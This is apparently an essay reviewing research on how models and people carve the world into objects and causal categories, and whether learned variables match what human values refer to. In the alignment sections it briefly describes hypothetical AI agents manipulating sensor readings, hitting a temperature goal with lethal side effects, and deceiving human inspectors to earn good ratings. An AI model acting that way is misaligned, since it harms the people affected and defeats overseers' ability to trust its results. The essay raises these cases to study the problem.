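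The researcher also influences which units a model finds by setting the number of slots. *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* (2023) proposes separate scores for splitting objects too finely and merging them too much, because a single score doesn't distinguish these errors. The training task also affects the units. According to *Learning 3D object-centric representation through prediction* (2024), Slot Attention tends to group scattered patches of background that have similar colours. The paper's model predicts how each object will appear to move, so a misplaced boundary leads to a bad prediction.

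*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* argues that what an object is functionally can't be separated from its affordances, the interactions it allows. It treats two representations as equivalent if they behave identically under every available interaction. On this view, someone has a reason to divide a convoy into cars if they can stop one of the cars, but not if they can only watch. This explains why a mechanic and a traffic planner use different units, but not why they would agree on how many cars are in the street.

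### How infants pick out objects

Infants seem to start from more specific expectations. *Why Not Just Features?* describes the standard view as "object-first". On this view, infants perceive objects as cohesive things that move continuously through space and time, and use location and motion to tell one object from another. Until about 12 months, they don't appear to use differences in features to infer that there are two objects when they haven't seen both at once.

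*Primary Cognitive Categories Are Determined by Their Invariances* summarises the criteria of Elizabeth Spelke and her colleagues, which include continuity, solidity (two objects don't occupy the same place), gravity, and inertia (objects are expected not to change their motion abruptly).

Brady and colleagues connect irreducibility to Spelke's idea, because pixels that share a position move together. But cohesion is stricter than irreducibility, since the turning wheels share an angle without forming a connected body. Cohesion also doesn't remove the ambiguity between parts and wholes, because a wheel is as cohesive as a car. The theorem is about single images, so it doesn't cover continuity, which concerns a path through time.

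Models for video have to keep track of each object from one frame to the next. *iSEE* (2026) gives an example from KITTI, a collection of street videos filmed from a car, in which a cyclist passes in front of another car. iSEE's slot is back on the car when it reappears, but an earlier model's slot moves from the hidden car to the cyclist. A model that makes this mistake could find the right number of objects in every frame and still follow the wrong one.

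*Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* makes a similar distinction between individuation, which is knowing that there are two things, and identification, which is knowing that there is a yellow ball and a pink bear. Infants have trouble remembering which features belong to an object while it is out of sight.

### Individuals that people value

Agents such as people are harder to track than a ball because they violate inertia by starting and stopping on their own. They can also disappear for years and come back looking different. *Motion, identity and the bias toward agency* reports that when an object disappears for a moment, infants and adults rely more on its path than on its features to identify it. After a longer absence nobody has seen the path, so an infant who wakes up to find that things have moved must recognise them by their features. Path and features are not enough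 to identify a friend who left as a child and returns as an adult, so people also rely on memories, documents and what others say.

The returning friend will also have had experiences that nobody at home observed. *Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models* (2026) notes that current video generation models usually bring a target back in the state in which it left, as if events had stopped while it was out of view. Such a model may treat the friend as the same individual but be wrong about what happened to them while they were away.

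For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether an object, such as a coin, is the original or a replacement. But in an experiment described in *Cognitive Metaphysics*, children aged 3 to 6 brought a favourite toy to a laboratory and saw a machine that seemed to make copies. Most chose the toy they believed was the original, and some were too afraid to let their toy go into the machine. A list of the toy's properties would not explain this preference, because the copy was supposed to have the same properties.

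Methods that group states by their effects or predictions can't represent a child's preference for an original toy over a perfect copy. Suppose someone copies the toy atom for atom and shuffles the two out of sight, leaving no trace of which is which. Whether the original is now on the left or the right is a fact about the past that doesn't affect any present measurement or the probability of any future one. Causal feature learning would therefore put the two cases in the same cell, and computational mechanics would put their histories in the same causal state.

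Perfect copies of people don't exist, and most people leave enough traces for others to identify them. But tracking the body correctly isn't enough for anyone who values the person. When someone dies, the body remains a cohesive object on a continuous path, so a program that tracks objects by cohesion and continuous motion would report nothing missing.

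## Do people and machines form the same causal categories?

People group objects by what they cause as well as by how they look. A medicine and a poison can both be white tablets, but people treat them as different kinds of thing. Psychologists have studied how people choose such groups, mostly with small artificial systems in which the experimenter decides every effect. In simple cases, people's groups match the causal partition. But names and previously learned categories also influence how people group things, and the causal partition doesn't depend on either.

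### Blickets

Gopnik and Sobel (2000), in *Detecting blickets*, built a machine that lit up and played music when someone put certain objects on it. In three studies, children aged 2 to 4 saw an object called a "blicket" set off the machine. They then saw other objects, some of which also set it off, and had to say which ones were blickets. Children as young as 30 months based their answers on whether an object set off the machine, although this property was new to them. Preschoolers can prioritize such causal information over an object's appearance.

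An algorithm that took the machine's response as the effect would form the same two groups as the children, because each object either sets off the machine or doesn't. The design almost guarantees this agreement, since there is only one effect to consider and the experimenter gives the child a name for an object that produces it. The studies show that young children can use a causal category, but not which category they would choose if several were available.

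### How much difference does the cause make?

One theory of that choice uses the contrast, which is the difference a cause makes to the probability of an effect:

ΔP = P(e | c) − P(e | not c).

Liljeholm and Cheng (2007) trace this measure to work by Jenkins and Ward in 1965. Lien and Cheng (2000), in *Distinguishing Genuine from Spurious Causes*, propose that people describe a cause at whichever level gives the largest contrast. This would explain why people blame lung cancer on smoking cigarettes rather than on smoking one brand or inhaling fumes in general. Narrowing the cause to "smoking Virginia Slims" would reduce the contrast because smokers of other brands, many of whom also get cancer, would count as people without the cause. Broadening it to "inhaling fumes" would reduce the contrast because the category would include harmless fumes such as steam.

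For an example with invented numbers, suppose a gardener tries four plant foods in two gardens. The gardener gives each food to the same number of plants, and 10% of unfed plants bloom.

| Food | Plants that bloom, garden 1 | Plants that bloom, garden 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 90% | 90% |
| Green | 90% | 70% |
| Red | 10% | 10% |
| Yellow | 10% | 10% |

We can describe the cause at three levels, comparing blue food with the other foods, cool colours with warm ones, or any food with none:

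| Description of the cause | ΔP, garden 1 | ΔP, garden 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Blue food | .53 | .60 |
| Cool-coloured food | .80 | .70 |
| Any food | .40 | .35 |

In garden 2, for instance, 90% of plants given blue food bloom, compared with an average of 30% for the other foods, so the contrast for blue is .60. The contrast is highest for cool colours in both gardens, so we would expect people to say that cool-coloured food makes plants bloom. The causal partition also groups the colours this way in garden 1, where blue and green have the same effect and so do red and yellow. In garden 2 it has three cells, with blue and green in separate cells because green food works less well.

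A tolerance of .2 would merge blue and green again, but the contrast also depends on how often each food occurs. Suppose the gardener in garden 2 feeds five times as many plants with red food and five times as many with yellow. About 15% of the plants without blue food now bloom, so the contrast for blue rises to .75, while the contrast for cool colours stays at .70. The best description changes from "cool" to "blue", although each food has the same effect as before. The causal partition does not depend on how many plants get each food.

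Cheng and Novick (1992) argue in *Covariation in Natural Causal Induction* that people judge causes by calculating contrasts over a "focal set" of events, which depends on the context. In a forest, oxygen is present whether or not there is a fire, so people don't call it the cause. In a factory that keeps oxygen out of a chamber, a leak could start a fire, and people there might well blame the oxygen.

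The contrast rule and the causal partition both require someone to choose the effect first. Lien and Cheng assume that some effects, such as lung cancer, already matter to people. They also restrict their theory to causes and effects with two values, so it doesn't explain how people would choose between three doses of a drug and ten.

### The gardener's assistant

To test the rule, Lien and Cheng asked 96 students to imagine applying for a job with a gardener. The students saw how many plants bloomed after being fed each of 46 substances, which differed in colour and shape. Cool colours made most plants bloom for half of the students, and irregular shapes, meaning those without rotational symmetry, did so for the rest. In the colour group, the average contrast was .46 for a particular shade, .52 for a colour such as yellow, .67 for warm against cool, and .44 for all colours together.

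The students then sorted substances by what causes blooming. In the most informative tests, a new substance shared an irrelevant feature exactly with one old substance and only the broad causal category with another. For example, students could group a substance of a new warm colour with one of exactly the same shape or with one of a different warm colour. In the colour group, 56% chose the other warm colour, compared with 2% of the shape group. In the equivalent test for irregular shapes, 69% of the shape group chose the other irregular shape, compared with 6% of the colour group. In a second experiment with 56 students and similar tests, the corresponding figures were 88% for warm colours and 55% for irregular shapes.

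The causal evidence clearly changed how students grouped the substances, but many of them didn't find the predicted level. The results also can't distinguish the contrast rule from the causal partition, because the warm colours all worked about equally badly and either rule would group them together. Lien and Cheng say that the contrast rule has "barely been tested".

The students also used their new categories to interpret confounded data. They heard that the gardener's friend had fed a new substance to five plants in a distant country, and that four had bloomed. Either the substance or the location could have caused the blooming. From what they had learned, the shape group should expect this irregularly shaped, warm-coloured substance to work, and the colour group should expect it not to. Students rated whether it would work in the gardener's own yard, from −4 (certainly not) to 4 (certainly).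 Among those who had sorted correctly, the shape group was confident that it would work, while the colour group was mostly unsure.

In the second experiment, the friend fed the plants two substances at once, so either one could explain the blooming. The colour group now rejected the irregular, warm-coloured substances with more confidence. One of these substances got an average rating of −1.9 from the colour group and 2.8 from the shape group, although both groups had heard the same report from the friend.

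Like the students, the classifier trained in the last step of causal feature learning can predict what a new substance will do without an experiment on it. But the students apparently also considered whether something else already explained the friend's results, which the classifier doesn't do.

### Expecting certain kinds of cause

People can also carry over knowledge about what kinds of cause to expect, which psychologists call a causal schema. Suppose a child has tried many blocks on a blicket machine. Half of them set it off 90% of the time and half only 10% of the time. A new block now sets it off once. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is one of the strong blocks is .9, so the chance that it will work next time is

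.9 × .9 + .1 × .1 = .82.

Someone who thought every strength from 0 to 1 was equally likely would estimate only 2/3. If all the strong blocks so far had been red, the child could also make a good guess about a new block without trying it.

A schema like this lets people learn a category from very few examples, but it can also mislead them. If the new block works half the time, the child will need several more trials to notice that it belongs to neither kind. The basic form of causal feature learning uses no such schema and has to estimate the probabilities from the data for each new effect.

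### Keeping old categories

The choice of categories can determine whether people notice a cause. Suppose events A and C always lead to an effect, while B and D never do. Someone who already groups A with B and C with D will see the effect half the time in each group and find no pattern. Waldmann and Hagmayer (2006) give this example in *Categories and causality*, where they tested whether people would drop an old grouping when new data favoured another.

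In their first experiment, 32 students learned to sort pictures of 16 invented viruses into two types, "hemovedic" and "allovedic". The viruses differed in brightness, size, number of corners and number of surface molecules. Half the students learned that a hemovedic virus has at least two of four features, such as being small, and the others learned that it has at least three. All the students then saw the same evidence about which viruses made animals' spleens swell. Viruses with three or four of the features always caused swelling, those with one or none never did, and those with two did half the time.

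The best estimate for a virus with two features was therefore 50%. Students who had learned to call these viruses hemovedic gave an average of 66%, while those who had learned to call them allovedic gave 46%. If the students had relied entirely on the old categories, they would have answered 78% and 22%, because 7 of the 9 hemovedic viruses and 2 of the 9 allovedic viruses caused swelling. Their estimates therefore reflected both the old categories and what they had seen.

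Two further experiments, each with 48 students, showed when this happens:

- Waldmann and Hagmayer told some students that a roll of a die had chosen the sorting rule, and called the groups A and B. The two averages were then 42% and 46%, with no sign of influence from the old groups. Students who learned the groups as scientific types gave 55% and 41%.
- They replaced the swollen spleen with whether people liked the virus's picture. The scientific types affected predictions about spleens but had no detectable effect on predictions about liking.

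People therefore keep only the old categories they believe are real kinds that could plausibly produce the new effect. The students who learned arbitrary groups had noticed how often each group went with swelling, but apparently chose not to use this information.

In a follow-up by Waldmann, Meder and colleagues (2009), *The tight coupling between category and causal learning*, participants started without category labels. They tended to form groups that predicted one effect well. In all three experiments, they then reused these groups to predict another effect, even though new groups would have predicted it better.

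The causal partition for swollen spleens depends only on how viruses affect spleens. It would therefore be the same for both halves of the class in the first experiment, but people's categories depend on the order in which they learned things. Waldmann and Hagmayer suggest that people try to avoid having many competing ways to classify the same objects. Ten yes-or-no effects could require ten groupings, and a single partition that kept all their distinctions could have up to 1,024 cells. People seem willing to keep a few coarse categories and accept some errors.

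Relying on a virus's type is often sensible. If viruses of one type share a hidden biology, the type is a good guide to effects that nobody has studied, especially when data are scarce. Relying on type becomes a disadvantage when there is plenty of evidence that another grouping is better.

### How much detail do people want?

People also have to decide how finely to divide a cause and which other causes to mention. A parent explaining a toddler's tantrums could say whether the child napped or how many minutes the nap lasted, and might or might not mention the time of day. Kinney and Lombrozo (2024), in *Building compressed causal models of the world*, propose that people prefer the simplest causal description unless it loses information that matters for their decisions. They report that the judgements of 2,364 participants in six studies fit this theory. The last three studies looked at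 how people evaluate, produce and represent causal claims.

A trained pigeon, a standard example in philosophy, shows what the theory measures. In this version, with invented probabilities, half of the targets are red and half of the red ones are scarlet. If the pigeon pecks at every red target and nothing else, "red or not" takes one bit to record and removes one bit of uncertainty about pecking. Recording whether a red target is scarlet takes another half bit and removes no more uncertainty, so people should leave it out.

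Now suppose the pigeon always pecks at scarlet targets but at only 80% of other red ones. "Red or not" removes .76 bits of uncertainty about whether it pecks, while a variable that also separates scarlet from other reds removes .81. A strict causal partition would keep scarlet separate. The causal information bottleneck would do so only if β, the weight it gives to control over the effect, is above about 9. In Kinney and Lombrozo's theory, the choice depends on what people intend to do. Someone who wants the pigeon to peck fairly reliably can use any red target, but someone betting on the next peck would want to know the shade.

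The earlier *Lossy Compression and the Granularity of Causal Representation* (Kinney and Lombrozo, 2023) found in three studies with 1,391 participants that people preferred simpler causal models, all else equal, and tolerated some loss of information. The six-study paper also reports an experiment whose results the contrast rule does not predict. The rule may therefore be a good approximation to how people choose categories in some settings, but it isn't the whole explanation.

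The level of detail in a causal claim can also reveal what the speaker cares about. In *Tell me your (cognitive) budget, and I'll tell you what you value*, Kinney and Lombrozo consider the claim that living near many families with children increases bicycle purchases. They compare it with a version that specifies an affluent neighbourhood. Both could fit the same data, but the second suggests that the speaker thinks affluence is important.

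Shin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing causal stories*, point out that Kinney and Lombrozo's participants evaluated descriptions that the experimenters supplied. Their own three experiments studied the models people build for themselves. Some participants learned which objects turned on a machine, and others predicted the movements of objects in a physical scene. In surprise memory tests, people misremembered details that had not mattered to the task. A simplified causal model fitted their mistakes and their predictions about new cases better than a direct mapping from features to outcomes did.

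Forgetting an object's colour because it made no difference is what we would expect from someone who stores only the object's cell in the causal partition. If the colour matters for a later task, that person no longer knows it. Shin and colleagues attribute this simplification to people's limited mental resources, and cite evidence that people planning a route through a maze remember an obstacle better if it affected the route. Their experiments show the costs of simplifying more directly than the benefits, such as faster learning.

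### Do similar judgements mean similar categories?

None of these experiments gave the same pictures and effects to people and to an algorithm for discovering variables. Shin and colleagues describe most work on causal abstraction, including work by Chalupka and colleagues, as theoretical and not directly connected with how people think. Chalupka and colleagues used both people and networks in their handwritten-digit experiment, but they trained the networks to match people's answers.

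Judgements of similarity are easier to compare than causal categories. An experimenter can ask people which of three pictures is the odd one out, and check which two pictures have the most similar representations in a neural network. If the results usually match, people and the network organise the pictures in a similar way. They could still form different causal categories. A harmless milk snake looks much like a venomous coral snake, so people and the network might both group pictures of them together, even if only the people know that one of the snakes is dangerous.

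Lien and Cheng have evidence that people's causal categories can also differ from the categories they form by similarity. They asked 20 students who were not in the main experiment to sort the plant foods by similarity, once by colour and once by shape, in either order. Nobody separated warm from cool colours, or regular from irregular shapes, on the first attempt, and only one student ever sorted by regularity. Yet most students in the main experiment grouped the foods in these ways once the effects on plants gave them a reason to. So even if a network matched people's similarity judgements perfectly, we might still learn little from it about the categories people would form once they knew what the objects do.

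A person and a network can also agree for different reasons. Suppose the person sorts photographs by whether they show something alive, and the network sorts them by whether they show fur. They will agree on dogs and chairs but not on a teddy bear or a fish. A single agreement score could hide this difference if the collection contained few photographs like the last two, but comparing the dimensions behind the judgements would reveal it.

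### Categories learned from words

Language models get their categories from people, as do segmentation models trained on images that people have marked. They learn from text in which people have already chosen words such as "smoker", "virus" and "medicine" and described what these things do. If a language model uses the same category as people, this shows that it can learn human categories from human descriptions, but it isn't evidence that the category would emerge from pixels or sensor readings alone.

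A blicket test described in words has the same limitation. Shin and colleagues cite studies in which adults and children learned how causes combine and applied this knowledge to new situations. For example, one machine might need a single blicket to turn on, while another needs two at once. An experimenter could describe a series of trials to a language model and ask which objects are blickets. This would reasonably test whether the model draws the same conclusions as people, including the same mistakes. But the description would already divide the scene into objects and the machine's behaviour into "on" and "off". To test whether a system can find these variables itself, the experimenter would have to give it video of the trials.

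The virus experiments could help separate the two kinds of learning. Like the students, a language model might rely more on a scientific type than on an arbitrary pile, because people write about viruses as real kinds that cause disease. An algorithm given only the pictures and their effects would have no basis for treating the type and the pile differently.

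## Would the discovered variables be the ones human values refer to?

A machine could find excellent variables for prediction and control but none that represent what people want. This problem is easiest to see when an agent changes its model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model might not include them at all. The agent then faces an ontological crisis because its goal has no definite meaning in the new model.

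An agent could avoid an ontological crisis by defining its goal in terms of its sensor readings, which stay the same whatever model it uses. De Blanc rejects this because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and an agent rewarded for a reading may try to manipulate the reading. He proposes translating the goal from the old model to the new one. Let U be the utility of each state in the old model, and let φ be a map from new states to old ones. The utility of a new state s is U(φ(s)). If s resembles several old states, φ gives a probability for each, and the utility of s is the average of their utilities weighted by those probabilities. De Blanc looks for the φ, and a second map in the other direction, that best allow each model to stand in for the other when predicting movements and observations.

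His test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that there are five places. The best of ten runs matched the ends of the new model with the ends of the old one, and split the new middle place about equally between the two old inner places. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end.

Other goals translate less neatly. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, the same map would give a utility of 1 to the new second place and about .5 to the middle. Whether the middle place should count depends on why anyone wanted the agent in the second place, and neither model includes that reason. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models.

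People's values raise a similar problem even if nobody changes models. In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that human values are functions of latent variables in people's models of the world. People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, which they infer from the light and sound that reach them. They care about the true values of these variables, not their estimates. For example, someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago has had a happy life, even though they will never find out.

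Some of the variables that human values refer to may not correspond to anything in the world. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. An AI that used this person's model would make bad predictions, but an accurate model might have no variable for ghosts. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in someone's model, and what "correspond" means. Searching for the best match doesn't solve it. The search might translate "the ghosts are happy" as "the floorboards are quiet", because there is always a best match, even if it is a poor one.

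### What a discovered variable must preserve

If a value concerns something real, we can state exactly what a discovered variable needs. Let U(x) be how much someone values microstate x, and let f be the discovered variable. U can be expressed through f if and only if, for all microstates x and y,

f(x) = f(y) implies U(x) = U(y).

If all microstates with the same value of f have the same utility under U, each value of f can take that shared utility. If two microstates x and y have the same value of f but different utilities, any goal based on f has to treat them as equally good although the person doesn't. So for a goal based on f to match the person's values, the partition for f must be the same as the partition for U, or finer.

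So f doesn't have to be the variable that people use. Suppose a parent cares only about whether a child has a fever. A machine that records body temperature in tenths of a degree can represent this, even if it has no separate variable for fever. But if the parent also cares whether the temperature is 38 °C or 41 °C, a machine that records only "fever" or "no fever" leaves out information the parent cares about.

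This condition is necessary but far from sufficient. The complete microstate satisfies it for every possible U, but a machine that has only microstates has not yet found any macro-level variables. Even a coarse f does not determine the goal. If f has ten values, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to divide them into "good" and "bad", and someone must still say which one people want.

Small violations of the condition can also become large ones when a machine acts on f. Suppose f is the temperature of a room and omits the level of carbon monoxide. Almost every room at 20 °C has safe air, but a machine told to keep the room at 20 °C as cheaply as possible might burn charcoal indoors, producing one of the rare microstates with that temperature and deadly air. As with the shop owners who raised total sales in different ways, the result depends on which microstate the machine uses to realise the chosen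 value.

### Why people and machines might share variables

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different minds would learn to use certain summaries of the world because those summaries are so useful for prediction. If the variables that people value are among them, a machine could find them without copying a human brain.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, cite language as evidence that different minds use the same variables. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what it might mean. The paper also cites the success of merging parts of different neural networks. Neither observation rules out that the shared variables come from similar brains or similar training rather than from the world, but the paper gives conditions under which agreement doesn't depend on how the two minds are built.

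Divide the data into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- Redundancy: Λ can be worked out from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately meets both conditions when the parts are two separate regions of the gas. Either region is enough to determine the temperature, and once it is known, the particles in one region provide almost no information about those in the other.

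Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem states that if a variable M satisfies mediation and a variable R satisfies redundancy, then R must be a function of M. When M is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, but the value of R calculated from X₁ must still always equal the value calculated from X₂. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so M determines R.

This gives a way to meet the condition from the previous section. Suppose what someone values can be worked out from either of two parts of the world alone. Then any discovered variable that explains all of the dependence between those parts is fine-grained enough to express what they value, whatever method found the variable.

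The theorem also has an approximate form, which Wentworth and Lorell illustrate with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips the coin 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias is a mediator. Whether most flips are heads is almost redundant, because the batches usually agree unless the bias is close to one half. On average, seeing one batch leaves .058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. By the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most twice as much uncertainty about the majority, or about .12 bits. So if a person thinks of the coin as "favouring heads" and a machine stores the odds of heads, the machine can translate the person's concept as "odds above 1".

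"Favours heads" is not a natural latent, because it fails mediation. Even among coins that favour heads, a first batch with 900 heads predicts a second batch with about 900. The exact bias satisfies mediation perfectly, but it cannot be recovered exactly from either batch, since 1,000 flips of a nearly fair coin leave an uncertainty of about .016 in the bias. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover from each batch but leaves more of the dependence between the batches unexplained.

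For two agents, Alice and Bob, the paper asks when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of whatever variable Bob uses. It assumes that:

- they give the same probabilities for everything in the two parts
- they agree on how to divide the data into those parts
- each agent's latent variable fully explains the dependence between the parts.

Under these assumptions, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her variable is a natural latent. The "if" follows from the theorem about M and R. For the "only if", Bob is allowed to use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since nothing about X₁ remains uncertain once he knows it. He could also use X₂, so Alice's variable must be a function of each part separately, which is the redundancy condition. If both agents use natural latents, each agent's variable is a function of the other's, so the variables differ only in their labels.

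Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't contradict the proofs that hidden variables can't be recovered from observation alone. The theorem concerns only information that two parts of the data share, while rotating a disc's size and brightness changes how a model divides the information in one picture. The theorem resembles the result that two cameras can identify the state of a river as a block.

The theorem may apply to promises. If Ann promises to repay Ben and does, the fact that she kept her promise is normally recorded in both their brains, and perhaps in both their bank accounts. The distance between the brains doesn't matter, whereas distance does matter in renormalization.

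However, neither condition involves interventions. A commenter on an earlier blog post, also called *Natural Latents*, distinguishes a variable that summarizes many parts from one that can be used to act on them. Pressing on one part of a gear turns the whole gear. Hospital records and pharmacy sales may both reveal the size of a flu outbreak, but changing either one doesn't cure anybody. A natural latent can therefore define a goal without showing a machine how to achieve it.

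### How well do the assumptions fit human concepts?

Someone has to choose how to divide the system into parts, and that choice can determine which variables are natural. The temperature of a gas can be estimated from the energy of N of its molecules with a typical relative error of about √(2/(3N)), which is 0.003% for a billion molecules but 47% for three. Temperature is therefore a natural latent between two regions large enough for a person to feel, but not between two groups of three molecules. Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that some data have no natural latent, not even an approximate one.

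Agreement on predictions is another demanding assumption, since people want powerful AI systems partly to predict things that people can't. A defender can reply that the agents only need to agree about the two parts in question. A doctor and a much better diagnostic program might disagree about who will fall ill next year but agree about what a patient's pulse and breathing show now. The theorem doesn't help where people's beliefs are badly wrong, as with ghosts.

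*Abstractions are not Natural*, a post by a critic of the hypothesis, argues that shared concepts come almost entirely from similarities between the minds that share them. It compares two programs that play a game on a six-by-six grid of pixels. Both receive the same grid, can flip pixels between black and white, and have to keep their code short. One scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half, and the other for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the middle. The concept "top half" is useful to the first program and "rim" to the second, and neither concept is coarser than the other.

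Wentworth replied that such narrow agents may well use different concepts, but that agents capable of pursuing many different goals should use the same discrete set of concepts. They could instead simulate every particle, but that would take vastly more computation. He accepted that it would be evidence against the hypothesis if capable agents with different goals did not converge on the same concepts.

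The pixel game is a weak test of this claim because the starting colours are random, so no pixel predicts any other and the grid has no structure for the programs to share. But some things people value could resemble the scoring rules, with boundaries that reflect people's needs more than any pattern in the environment. For example, "too hot to sleep" depends on temperature, but the threshold depends on human bodies. Another commenter points out that if both programs played on the same board, each would have a reason to learn the other's concepts to predict its moves. A machine that deals with people has the same reason to learn people's concepts, however strange.

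Even if human concepts are natural, there may be too many of them. Charlie Steiner, in *One problem with natural abstractions is there's too many of them*, notes that people talk about one another in many ways and use the phrase "human values" for several different abstractions. If one of these is natural, most of the others probably are too, and they might even form a continuum. Similarly, "healthy" could mean free of disease, able to do what one wants, or likely to live a long time. A marathon runner with a hidden heart defect may be healthy in some of these senses but not others, as may a happy wheelchair user, and a machine might have a good variable for each sense.

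*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that some abstractions are more natural than others, and that the most natural one may be a minimal variable capturing what the acceptable versions of human values have in common. A commenter objects that this seems to concede that the values people would like a machine to pursue are not themselves the natural abstraction. This is a good objection, because a common core can settle only the cases where all the versions agree, such as whether a child with a high fever and no appetite is healthy, and a machine would most need guidance where they disagree. A machine can keep all the variables, so having many becomes a problem only when someone says "keep people healthy" and the machine has to choose one.

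A trained network might also lack the variable that a more thorough learner would find. According to Steiner's next post, *Take 5*, training puts little pressure on a network to learn a second way of solving a problem once it has learned one that works. A network that recognises healthy people by their rosy cheeks may not learn any other sign of health.

There is little direct evidence about the concepts that matter most. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes work on natural latents for returning repeatedly to gases, dogs, trees and biased coins, and very rarely considering friendship, loyalty or goodness. Its proposed test cases include monogamy and consciousness. Commenters add chairs, which may have nothing in common except that one person can sit on them. They also suggest honesty as a test case. A person who sets poisoned bait for ants deceives them, but few people would call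 this dishonest, perhaps because people don't communicate with ants. If honesty applies only between beings that deal with each other as rough equals, it is unclear whether a far more capable machine would apply the concept to its dealings with people.

### Values that leave no second record

The redundancy condition excludes facts that are recorded in only one place or nowhere. If someone shuffles a painting and a perfect copy, many people still care which is the original, as with the child's favourite toy. U can express this preference if it is defined over whole histories instead of present microstates, but the fact it depends on still isn't redundant between past and present.

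This is probably rare, because real paintings have brushwork, sale records and witnesses, and these separate sources usually show which one is the original. But people can use this evidence only while it survives, and a machine that could make perfect copies could probably also forge sale records.

Private experience is a more serious case because people care so much about it. Suppose a patient who can't move wakes during an operation, feels pain, and later remembers nothing. Let X₁ be the patient's brain during the operation and X₂ be everything else. The pain can be inferred at most from X₁, not from X₂, so it isn't redundant. Bob is allowed to use X₂ as his latent variable. He would then predict perfectly well how the two parts depend on each other, but he would have no variable for the pain.

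The defender can divide the world into different parts. Several brain regions may carry information about pain, and pain could be a natural latent between two of them. This is plausible, but it requires someone to choose those regions because they already suspect that something in the brain matters. If an algorithm took the patient's later behaviour as the effect, nothing would direct it to search inside the brain.

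### Taking people's responses as the effect

Structure in the world doesn't determine which variables people value, so researchers need some information from people. The most direct method is causal feature learning with people's responses as the effect. The experiment with handwritten digits did this successfully, but digits are an unusually favourable case, because an image that looks like a 7 to most people is a 7.

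Wentworth describes a case where a world can look better than it is. An AI shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks which are better. In some of the worlds, there is a genocide in a country that gets little attention. The person ranks such a world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but otherwise notices nothing wrong. The AI concludes that people want mass killings to stay out of the news.

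A world with a hidden genocide and a world without one are in the same cell for this effect, because both get the same response. The person values them very differently, so the variable fails the condition that f(x) = f(y) implies U(x) = U(y). More pictures of the same kind wouldn't help, because the method has correctly found what causes the response.

One reply is to have people rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures of the results. Wentworth answers that people can't work out all the consequences of an action, and that their models of the world may be too inaccurate to get even the main ones right. Some actions might not fit into their models at all, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted into a premodern thinker's.

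A better reply is to give people time, instruments and access before they respond. An inspector who can visit the country and interview witnesses will respond differently to the two worlds, which puts the worlds in separate cells. Each such improvement makes the partition finer where it matters. It also gives a machine rewarded for good responses a reason to deceive the inspectors, so the method is safest when hiding a problem is harder than fixing it.

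No response can capture some of the things people value. *The Pointers Problem Distilled* gives the examples of another person's inner experience and the condition of beings that nobody knows exist. People's choices also don't reveal how much they care about strangers those choices don't affect. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem, because an AI has to predict the rest of people's values from the limited sample their actions show.

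### Learning concepts from labels

Another method uses examples that people have labelled with a concept, such as photographs marked "happy", to try to identify the hidden variable behind the label. The goal is to recover happiness itself, not people's reaction to the photograph.

The framework of Yi and colleagues shows what this requires. In their running example, a label a changes the distribution of a hidden concept c according to

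P(c | a) ∝ q(c) exp(f(a) · c),

and the concept then generates the picture. Here q is a baseline distribution, and f(a) is the strength of the label's influence. If c is a person's happiness and f(a) is 1 for the label "happy", then a happiness of 2 becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times more common relative to a happiness of 0. The labels can be noisy, since they only need to shift the distribution. But the picture must depend on the label only through the concept.

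Labels from people who have seen only the photographs may break this rule. By Bayes' theorem,

log [P(x | "happy") / P(x)] = log [P("happy" | x) / P("happy")].

The left side is how much more common picture x is among the photographs labelled "happy", which is what the method learns from. The right side depends on the picture only through how likely people are to apply that label to it. If people label every smile as happy, even a forced one, the hidden variable that best fits the data is the smile. Labelling then has the same weakness as using people's responses as the effect, since both reflect what looks good.

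The labels have to come from someone who knows more than the picture shows. Researchers could pair each photograph with what the person in it wrote in a diary that evening. Some people who smiled would report a miserable day, which would help the method distinguish smiling from happiness. Diaries can be wrong too, but a diary or a friend's account is unlikely to mislead in the same way as a smile, so labels from several sources are better than more labels from one.

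Natural abstractions could help most with identifying which variables human values refer to. If there are 1,000 candidate variables, ten well-chosen yes-or-no labels could be enough to pick out one, because each label can rule out half of those that remain. If the candidates form a continuum, as Steiner suspects they might, no finite number of labels can single one out, although more labels would narrow the range.

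Labels can't distinguish between two variables that agree on every labelled example and differ only in other conditions. A machine that acts on the world can create such conditions itself, for example by finding a drug that makes people smile without making them happy. Researchers would need labelled examples in which the variables differ, so they would have to think of the difference beforehand.

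Researchers could learn to recognise pain in brain recordings using labels from patients who are awake and can describe it. But applying the result to the patient in the operating theatre, who can't move or remember, assumes that pain looks the same in that patient's brain, and the patient can't give a report to confirm it.
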